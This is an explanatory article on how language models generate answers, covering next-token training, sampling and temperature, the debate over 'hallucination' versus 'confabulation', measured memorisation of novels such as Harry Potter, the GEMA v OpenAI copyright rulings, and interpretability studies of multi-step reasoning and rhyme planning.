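# How language models produce plausible answers: recall, pattern completion and fabrication

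## How a language model turns training text into an answer

A large language model is a neural network, essentially a very long calculation, that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. What the model retains from that text is stored in its weights, the numbers in the calculation that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward.

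The model answers a question by writing one small piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. The procedure is the same for every question, but it produces different kinds of answers. One answer repeats a paragraph of a novel almost word for word, another gives a correct date in a sentence that nobody has written before, and another cites a court case that never took place. These answers can look alike, so to tell them apart researchers have had to search training data, experiment on the insides of networks, and ask the same question many times.

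### Training on the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. "River" might be one token, while an unusual surname might be split into four or five.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in real text. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to mark the predictions by hand.

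Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrates this training with a vocabulary of four letters and a training text of one word, "hello". His network was of an older type than today's models, but its training had the same aim. The word provides four training examples: "e" follows "h", "l" follows "he", another "l" follows "hel", and "o" follows "hell". Since "l" is followed by a different letter each time, the network must also use the letters before it. Given "h", the network in his illustration at first scores "h" at 1.0, "e" at 2.2, "l" at −3.0 and "o" at 4.1. These scores convert to probabilities of about 13% for "e", the correct letter, and 84% for "o". An algorithm then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would raise the score of "e" and lower the others, and adjusts the weight in that direction. Given "h" again,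 the network might now score "e" at 2.3. Pretraining consists of a vast number of these small adjustments.

What the nudges reduce is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens, x_t is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. A token given a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum. A token at 13% adds about 2 and a token at 1% about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. The loss never reaches zero on ordinary text, because many names can follow "My sister's name is".

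To lower the loss, the weights have to capture spelling and grammar, and then a good deal about the world. For example, a model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" predicts web text better than one that does not. But the formula compares the model's predictions only with the text as written, so learning a mistake that thousands of websites repeat lowers the loss just as learning a fact does. The formula also does not reward leaving a blank instead of guessing.

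A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may add more questions, as if it were writing an exam. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically begin by training the model to predict the assistant's side of example conversations, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. They then have people or other models rate alternative answers, and adjust the weights so that answers like the better-rated ones become more probable. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the rater. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method of training on ratings, as a way to make harmful or misleading output less frequent. Post-training can also make "I don't know" a more probable reply, but the assistant still produces its answer token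 by token from a probability distribution.

### What happens between the question and the next token

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, every token in the context (the instructions, the conversation so far and any supplied documents) starts as a long list of numbers at its own position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers as processing it within a single position.

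Neither component overwrites the list of numbers. Each computes a contribution and adds it on, so that every position carries a running total, the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top:

new total = old total + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

To continue "The capital of France is", a model must predict the next token from the running total at the position of "is", which starts with no information about France. In rough outline, attention can bring in information from the positions of "France" and "capital", and MLP layers can use the combination to update the running total in a way that makes "Paris" more likely.

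The residual stream is therefore also the channel through which early layers affect later ones, and its capacity is limited. *Talking Heads*, a study of such channels, found that models write features, the internal traces of recognisable concepts, into small parts of the stream, where later layers read them. In GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, a part with only three dimensions tracks the order of items in a list. When it has to hold too many items, the model has trouble copying the right one, even though the whole list is in the context.

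After the final layer, the model turns the running total at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

### From scores to a sentence

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose someone asks where a famous scientist was born, and the model has already written "She was born in". A real model scores many thousands of tokens, but this example has only three. Lisbon scores 6, Porto 3 and Braga 2. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, giving 403.4, 20.1 and 7.4, and divides each result by their sum, 430.9. The probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. For an obscure scientist who hardly appears in the training text, the scores might be 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and the probabilities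 would be nearly equal, at about 37%, 33% and 30%.

Next the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, a step called sampling. For the famous scientist the draw nearly always gives Lisbon, while for the obscure one it might well give Braga. The sentence "She was born in Braga" is as fluent as the one about the famous scientist, and the 30% probability doesn't show in it. The model then predicts the following tokens from a context that includes Braga, so within a line or two it may add supporting detail, such as a childhood in the north of Portugal.

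Users of these systems can often set a temperature, a number by which the software divides all scores before softmax. These are the two cases again at three temperatures:

| Scores for Lisbon, Porto, Braga | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2 | 99.7%, 0.2%, 0.03% | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 73.6%, 16.4%, 10.0% |
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 40.2%, 32.9%, 26.9% | 36.7%, 33.2%, 30.1% | 35.0%, 33.3%, 31.7% |

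A low temperature makes output more predictable. Very near zero, the software takes the top-scoring token every time. When Karpathy tried this on a network trained on essays by the investor Paul Graham, the output kept repeating a single phrase about startups. For the obscure scientist, a temperature near zero would produce Lisbon on every attempt. The answer would look stable, but the model would have no more information about her birthplace than at a higher temperature.

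Real models show both shapes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat each question several times. Asked which European country has fado as its national music, it answered Portugal every time. Asked about the function of a protein named stard10, it gave four different answers, all in the tone of a textbook: a regulator of cell growth pathways, something to do with the cell's internal skeleton, an inhibitor in gene recombination, and a regulator of fat metabolism. The last came closest to the reference answer, which is that stard10 transports lipids.

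The shape of the distribution is not a direct measure of knowledge. A model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" when only the wording is uncertain, which is why Farquhar and colleagues compare the meanings of whole answers instead of their wording. A model can also concentrate its probability on a false answer if the training text repeated it often enough.

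### Three things people call retrieval

The procedure described so far doesn't open any documents, and the weights contain no folder or index of web pages. Each training text shifted many weights by tiny amounts, on top of the shifts from all the other texts, and the finished weights don't record which text caused which shift. As de Boer and colleagues put it, language models lack robust source tracking. When a model without a search tool names a source for a statement, it produces the name the same way it produced the statement.

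People say that a model "retrieves" an answer to mean at least three different things, including verbatim recall and factual recall. In verbatim recall, the model reproduces a passage of its training text exactly or nearly so. Given the opening words of a famous novel, it may continue with the author's own sentences, because its weights make each next word of that passage overwhelmingly probable. In factual recall, the model produces a fact without reproducing a particular passage. For example, Portugal and fado presumably appeared together in many differently worded training texts, and the weights retain the association without retaining any one of those sentences.

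The remaining sense, looking something up, involves a real document. The assistant sends a query to a search tool, software adds text from the retrieved pages to the context, and the model's attention layers can use that text as the model writes its answer. This is the only sense in which the user can open the source page and compare it with the answer.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives two invented examples of failure, one in recall and one in lookup. In the first, a model with no documents is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami, a novelist who could plausibly have won, instead of the actual winner, Jon Fosse. In the second, a model is asked for the capital of Freedonia, and the software supplies a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital.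 The model names a capital anyway and adds a population of two million. A page in the context makes a correct answer easier to produce and check, but the model still has to use it.

When recall fails and no page is available, the model still generates a next token from its probability distribution. The result is usually pattern completion: the model continues the text using regularities it learned from many texts, and the continuation need not appear in any of them. Karpathy trained a network on raw Wikipedia files, and it closed the formatting tags on its made-up pages in the correct nested order. De Boer and colleagues use "pattern completion" more broadly, for everything a language model produces, but that usage doesn't distinguish a recalled fact from an improvised one. Pattern completion is often what the user wants, as with a new limerick or a polite letter to a landlord. It becomes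 fabrication when it produces a specific item that is presented as real but does not exist. In the middle of a fake encyclopedia article, for example, Karpathy's network cited a nonexistent yahoo.com page whose address included a long string of letters and digits.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Karpathy wrote that the network had "hallucinated" the address. The word was already used in computing, and not always as a criticism. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces an early use to computer vision in 2000, where hallucinating meant adding plausible pixels to a blurred image to make it more useful. Later researchers used the word for objects that an image-recognition system reported but that were not in the picture.

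According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" in language research first meant a machine translation unrelated to the sentence it was supposed to translate. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used the term for any content that the source document did not support, even if it was true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an analysis of three summarisation systems in which 25% of the summaries contained such content. It also notes that a summary full of unsupported content could still do well on ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap with a reference text. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors as well.

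The older meanings of "hallucination" are still in use, and they can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model whose context lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but someone who studies factual questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should first state what counts as true, what information the model had, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. That seems sensible, since Maleki and colleagues collected 333 papers that define the term and found no consistent definition among them. Most people now use it broadly to mean a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

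Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination" altogether, because in psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, therefore argue for "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false memory produced without intent to deceive. According to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, Sergei Korsakoff described the symptom between 1887 and 1891 in patients with alcohol-related amnesia and called it "pseudo-reminiscences". *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, who has a memory impairment from brain damage and sincerely gives false answers. He says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can then have four children, he says they are adopted, which is untrue but consistent with his first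 answer.

A language model's behaviour plainly resembles that of the scientist from Braga, but de Boer and colleagues, who also prefer the term "confabulation", stress that the mechanisms differ fundamentally, since a language model has neither memories of its own past nor awareness. Researchers who study patients also disagree about the popular picture of confabulation as gap-filling. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out that people who confabulate do not do so about every gap. When asked who was president of Mexico in 1975, they tend to say that they don't know.

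Nor does the change of word satisfy everyone who dislikes "hallucination". Medical critics had complained that the older term stigmatises people with schizophrenia, and Maleki and colleagues observe that "confabulation" has its own connections to mental illness. They would rather speak of "fact fabrication". *Confabulation* (2024), which defends the term, concedes that both words are anthropomorphic and that many authors use them interchangeably. (Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in the technical sense of speech without regard for truth.)

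Definitions of confabulation vary as well. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word instead of "hallucination". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to any false content that a system states with confidence, and calls such content "a natural result" of designs that predict the next token. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring variant, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training text was wrong, and systematic failures of reasoning.

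The narrow definition is more useful because the errors need different remedies. Asking again will often expose an arbitrary guess, but if the model learned a misconception from its training text, it will give the same wrong answer each time. "Fabrication" is best reserved for the invented item itself, such as the Yahoo address, whether or not the model would invent the same one twice.

*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) argues that a confabulated memory can happen to be true, and that it is defective because it lacks a proper causal connection to the past. Something similar applies when a language model samples an answer. If the obscure scientist really was born in Lisbon, the model will be right about 37% of the time at temperature 1. Nobody would call those answers hallucinations, though the model produced them the same way as the wrong ones.

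## A novel reproduced word for word

The language model Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words. Meta released the model in 2024 with open weights, so anyone can download its roughly 70 billion weights and run it. It reproduces the book by verbatim recall, since the text is not in its context and it has no search tool. At almost every point in the novel, Llama assigns most of the probability to the token that J. K. Rowling wrote next.

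Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found this while studying a legal argument in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe language models as giant copying machines, and the companies reply that the weights hold only statistical correlations. Earlier researchers had mostly measured how often a model reproduces random samples of its training text. That gives an average rate, but a copyright case is about a particular book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 200 books one at a time on 14 open-weight models. They took the books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others had used for training.

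### Scoring a passage

The older test for verbatim recall is pass or fail. The tester gives the model a prefix, which is the beginning of a passage from its training text, and lets it continue with the top-scoring token at each step. The model passes if its continuation matches the original exactly. But most assistants sample their tokens instead of always taking the top-scoring one, so a model that fails this test might still produce the passage on one attempt in three.

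Cooper and colleagues calculate that chance directly. They take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, use the first 50 as the prefix, and ask how likely the model is to write the other 50 exactly. The answer is the product of 50 probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the book's actual token at position t, and each factor is the probability the model assigns to that token given the actual text before it. The researchers run the whole passage through the model once, without generating any text, and read off the probability of each true token, much as a training program does when it computes the loss. They also imitate a common sampling setting that limits each step to the 40 top-scoring tokens. If the true token at any step is not among those 40, the whole passage scores zero.

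Because the probabilities multiply, a little uncertainty at each token makes a long exact match very unlikely:

| Probability of each true token | Chance of all 50 in a row | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | fewer than 2 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 10^15 | about 10^15 |

A single unlikely token has a similar effect. If the model gives 49 of the 50 tokens a 99% chance each and the other a 1% chance, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.6%, compared with 61% if all 50 had a 99% chance.

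Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if it scores at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the model has to give the true tokens a probability of about 87% each on average to reach it. Famous passages can score far higher. A 30-billion-weight version of the first Llama scores 35.2% on a well-known quotation about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby*, so it would produce the exact words about once in every three attempts.

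To test whether a model that writes good English might reach 0.1% just by guessing well, Cooper and colleagues scored Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training text for Llama 3.1 had been collected. In one of them, Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the highest-scoring of about 62,000 passages had roughly a one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced, leaving aside the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers say they left whole copyrighted books out of its training text, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four small areas of the book scored above the threshold, and these contained widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, that were very likely in Phi 4's training text from other sources. The gap between the scores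 for new and memorised text is so wide that the 0.1% threshold, if anything, seems too strict.

### How much of the book is in the model

To cover a whole book, the researchers move the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which produces about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculate the book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one 50-token continuation above the threshold.

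For the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B reaches a coverage of 96.3% at a threshold of 0.1%. Coverage falls to 90.9% at a threshold of 1%, 75.4% at 10% and 43.3% at 50%. The last figure means that more than two fifths of the novel lies in 50-token passages that the model reproduces exactly at least half the time when given a suitable prefix.

The results for other books and models vary enormously. These are coverage figures at the 0.1% threshold, including models from the Chinese developers Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek:

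| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek v1 67B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 34.8% | 58.2% | 12.0% | 1.7% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8% | 73.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

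*Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Most of the 200 books have coverage closer to his than to Rowling's. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, most have coverage below 2%, and some of the covered text is boilerplate such as copyright notices. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, including many bestsellers, so heavily memorised books are probably rarer in Books3 as a whole than in their sample.

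An average across books hides all of this. When Cooper and colleagues drew passages at random from Books3, only about 0.6% scored above the threshold in Llama 3.1 70B. A company could truthfully quote that figure in court, but it doesn't measure how much of Rowling's book the model can reproduce.

Each test supplies 50 fresh tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that a model can write out a whole book. In a separate experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output to the end of the book. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992 against the original. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marks for italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Small errors did not build up, because nearly everything the model had written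 so far was Rowling's text. They describe the result as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

All the models in these tests simply continue text. Commercial assistants have also gone through post-training, but in January 2026 Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting long, near-verbatim passages of books from several of them.

### Why some passages and not others

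Three influences were already clear in 2022, when Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on a public collection called The Pile, so the researchers could search the training text and count how often each passage occurred. They used the pass-or-fail test with a 50-token continuation. For most of their comparisons they deliberately chose many repeated passages, which means that the percentages below show differences between conditions and not the share of all training text that a model has memorised. (For the largest model they put that share at 1% or more.)

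Repetition was one influence on how often the models reproduced a passage. They rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in The Pile, but the proportion they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900. This fits the way training works, since every copy pushes the weights towards predicting the same tokens in the same order. The models still reproduced some passages with very few copies word for word, so removing duplicates from the training text reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it.

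A model with ten times as many weights also reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Larger models are better at guessing, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether that explained the increase by giving the same passages to GPT-2, an older family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, a difference too large for better guessing to explain.

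The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the longer prefix revealed more of what the model had already memorised. A tester who uses only a short prefix may wrongly conclude that the model has not memorised a passage.

Newer results on books confirm this last effect and also show its limits. With 800-token prefixes, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rises from 12.5% to nearly 80%. But in Coates's book, much of which the same model has memorised, some sections stay below the threshold at every prefix length the researchers tried. The longest of these sections spans tens of thousands of characters.

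A model's size is a poor guide to how much of a particular book it has memorised. Llama 2 70B has a coverage of about 10% for James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and Llama 3.1 70B, with the same number of weights, has 76%. Newer Llama models usually memorise more than older ones of the same size. Models of similar size from different companies can also differ widely on the same book, even when the evidence suggests that all of them trained on it. Cooper and colleagues take this as a sign that developers' training choices matter a great deal, but they can't say exactly which choices produced the Harry Potter result. Repetition is an obvious candidate, because people quote popular books widely online. The seven largest models all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines with many copies online. Researchers would need to know how often a novel's text occurred in Meta's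 training data, and how often the model saw it, to confirm that repetition explains why the model memorised the whole book.

The method also undercounts. A continuation that differs from the original by one comma doesn't contribute to the score, although a reader would call it a copy. In follow-up work from 2026, the same group found that a different way of choosing tokens often produces a near-verbatim version of a passage that scored 0.1% on the first try, so a low score does not always mean that someone would need a thousand attempts. However, these experiments start from a piece of the real book, so they do not measure how much of an ordinary answer overlaps with text on the web.

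### Whether the weights contain a copy

The legal dispute is about whether a model's weights can amount to a copy of a work if a computer can regenerate the work from them, though nobody claims that the weights include a readable text file. Cooper and colleagues think they can. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage from its training text, the information must be somewhere in the weights, since "a model is not a magical portal", as one of them had written earlier. A six-token prompt that produces a novel is too short to supply that information.

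A German court reached a similar conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich largely ruled in GEMA's favour. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and simple requests for the words of a song led ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of them. Some answers included invented lines, mostly near the beginning or end, but the songs were still recognisable. The judges considered the matching text too long and complex to be a coincidence.

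OpenAI argued in its defence that its models hold patterns learned from the whole dataset, not particular works, and that users cause the output with their prompts. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports that OpenAI also argued that the model itself produces only probability distributions, which random sampling turns into text.

This describes the mechanism accurately, but it is a weak answer for a passage the model has memorised. If a model gives each true token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, sampling will return the whole passage exactly about three times in five. The judges did not require GEMA to show where in the weights the lyrics were. As Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains, they treated the weights as a "reproduction in any form", even if the form was a set of probability values. They also rejected OpenAI's appeal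 to the EU exception for text and data mining, reasoning that it covers temporary analysis and not lasting copies inside a model. They held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output, but dismissed GEMA's claims based on the songwriters' moral rights.

The ruling isn't final, because OpenAI has appealed. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), broadcast on 28 April, the company said that the decision rested on a misunderstanding of how AI models work. It said its models do not store copies of training data that someone could call up, but learn statistical relationships from very large datasets and use them to generate new results. The regional court had referred to a Hungarian case then before the EU's Court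 of Justice, C-250/25, which the European Audiovisual Observatory expected to clarify some of the same questions.

OpenAI's reply fits *Sandman Slim* much better than *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues found almost no memorised text from most of the books they tested, and the Munich ruling does not imply that a model contains every work in its training data. The researchers conclude that Llama 3.1 70B could count as a derivative work of *Harry Potter* under US law, although US courts had so far been unreceptive to that argument. They also think class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because each author would need a separate measurement for each model. One of the researchers, the law professor Mark Lemley, has represented AI companies in copyright cases. A copy inside a model might still be lawful as fair use. If it is not, US courts can award up to $150,000 for each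 work and order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model itself.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged that removing a song from a model is difficult. The article suggests output filters, licences, or retraining for future versions. A filter would stop users from seeing the lyrics but leave the weights unchanged, where the court had also found an infringement.

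GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against the AI music company Suno, n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared Suno's model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, formats that lose some detail but still reproduce the work. The comparison resembles a popular description of language models as compressed copies of the web. It also directly contradicts a UK court's decision in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The UK court had rejected the idea that a model copies its training data.

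## Working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in its training text, as Llama memorised *Harry Potter*, or it may have combined two separate facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires looking inside the network.

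Lindsey and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, did this and found that the model takes both routes at once.

### Drawing a map of one answer

Neurons, the individual units in a model's MLP layers, are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things. This apparently happens because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers using features, which are easier to interpret. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the training aimed to reproduce the output of the MLP layers as closely as possible with very few features active at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one token.

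The researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it most strongly. One of the Texas features, for example, responds to passages about the state's laws and government.

Replacing the MLP neurons with the features produces a rough copy of the model, called a replacement model. In tests that left out the easiest tokens, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers record how the original's attention layers moved information between positions and hold that pattern fixed. They also add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's activity. With both changes, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections appear in the results as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

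After these adjustments, the total input to any feature is a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here h_t is the input to feature t, a_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, and w is the strength of the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" becomes active when its input exceeds 3. A Texas feature with an activity of 5 and a connection strength of 0.4 contributes 2. A feature that promotes the names of capitals in general has an activity of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. Neither is enough alone, but together they reach 3.5 and activate the "Austin" feature.

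An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions for one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand, such as all those about Texas.

### Through Texas, and around it

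In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that promote the names of capital cities. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin", and both also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

A graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as Haiku in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting their activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but the capital-city features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the capital-city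 features but hardly changed the "Texas" features. When they inhibited the capital-city features, the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

The most persuasive test used a second prompt, about the capital of the state containing Oakland. Its graph had the same layout, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. The researchers then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence can't explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it referred to California. The researchers made similar swaps with other places, but needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

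The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip Texas. This shortcut is unsurprising, since the two cities must often appear together in text. Inhibiting "Dallas" can't separate the two routes, because both begin there. The California swap shows that the two-step route is strong enough to change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes when the model runs without intervention.

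Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since rebuilt the method for models with open weights and found the same arrangement in a weaker model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that a similarly worded Dallas prompt activated "Texas" features and then "Austin" features, again with shortcuts alongside.

A single prompt about a famous city is weak evidence for a general claim. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 similar questions for the same Gemma model, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features, and it found features for the correct state or country in 97 cases. The researchers found them by hand in two of the other three graphs, and the last had none. Suppressing the intermediate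 features made the correct capital less probable, and doubling their activity made it more probable. This was true even of questions the model had originally got wrong, so a wrong capital doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to identify the state.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The Dallas answer is one word long, but Haiku sometimes plans ahead when it writes longer answers, even though it predicts one token at a time. When researchers gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected the model to write the second line without much preparation and look for a rhyme at the end.

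The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, which had activated the two candidate words. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The same intervention at any other token in the prompt did not affect the final word.

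The chosen word also influenced the words leading up to it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, which helped to produce "like" well before the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues then activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the next line with that word. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model often changed the whole construction of the line, so it was composing towards a particular ending.

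Researchers found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the replacement model lacked features for the rhyming words or Haiku had not selected a rhyme in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that detecting a future word inside a model is not enough to show planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation has not affected the wording. They count a word as planned only if its representation causes the model both to write that word later and to prepare a suitable context for it.

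The researchers tested this definition on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest model they analysed, with 14 billion weights, usually got the article right, but did worse when they switched off its accountant features. In cases where a model failed, multiplying the corresponding features by five greatly improved the results, even in medium-sized models.

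Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. These models often identified a rhyme early but, unlike Haiku, seldom built the line around it. A disagreement about methods probably does not explain the difference, because Ameisen was also one of the main researchers on the Haiku study. Haiku may be larger, but Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

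Two other studies looked for rhyme information at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that this information is more pronounced in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. In *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, when the next line has to rhyme, but not after the second. A matching feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break. Choosing a rhyme in advance therefore seems to be something some models learn to do rather than a general property of next-token prediction.

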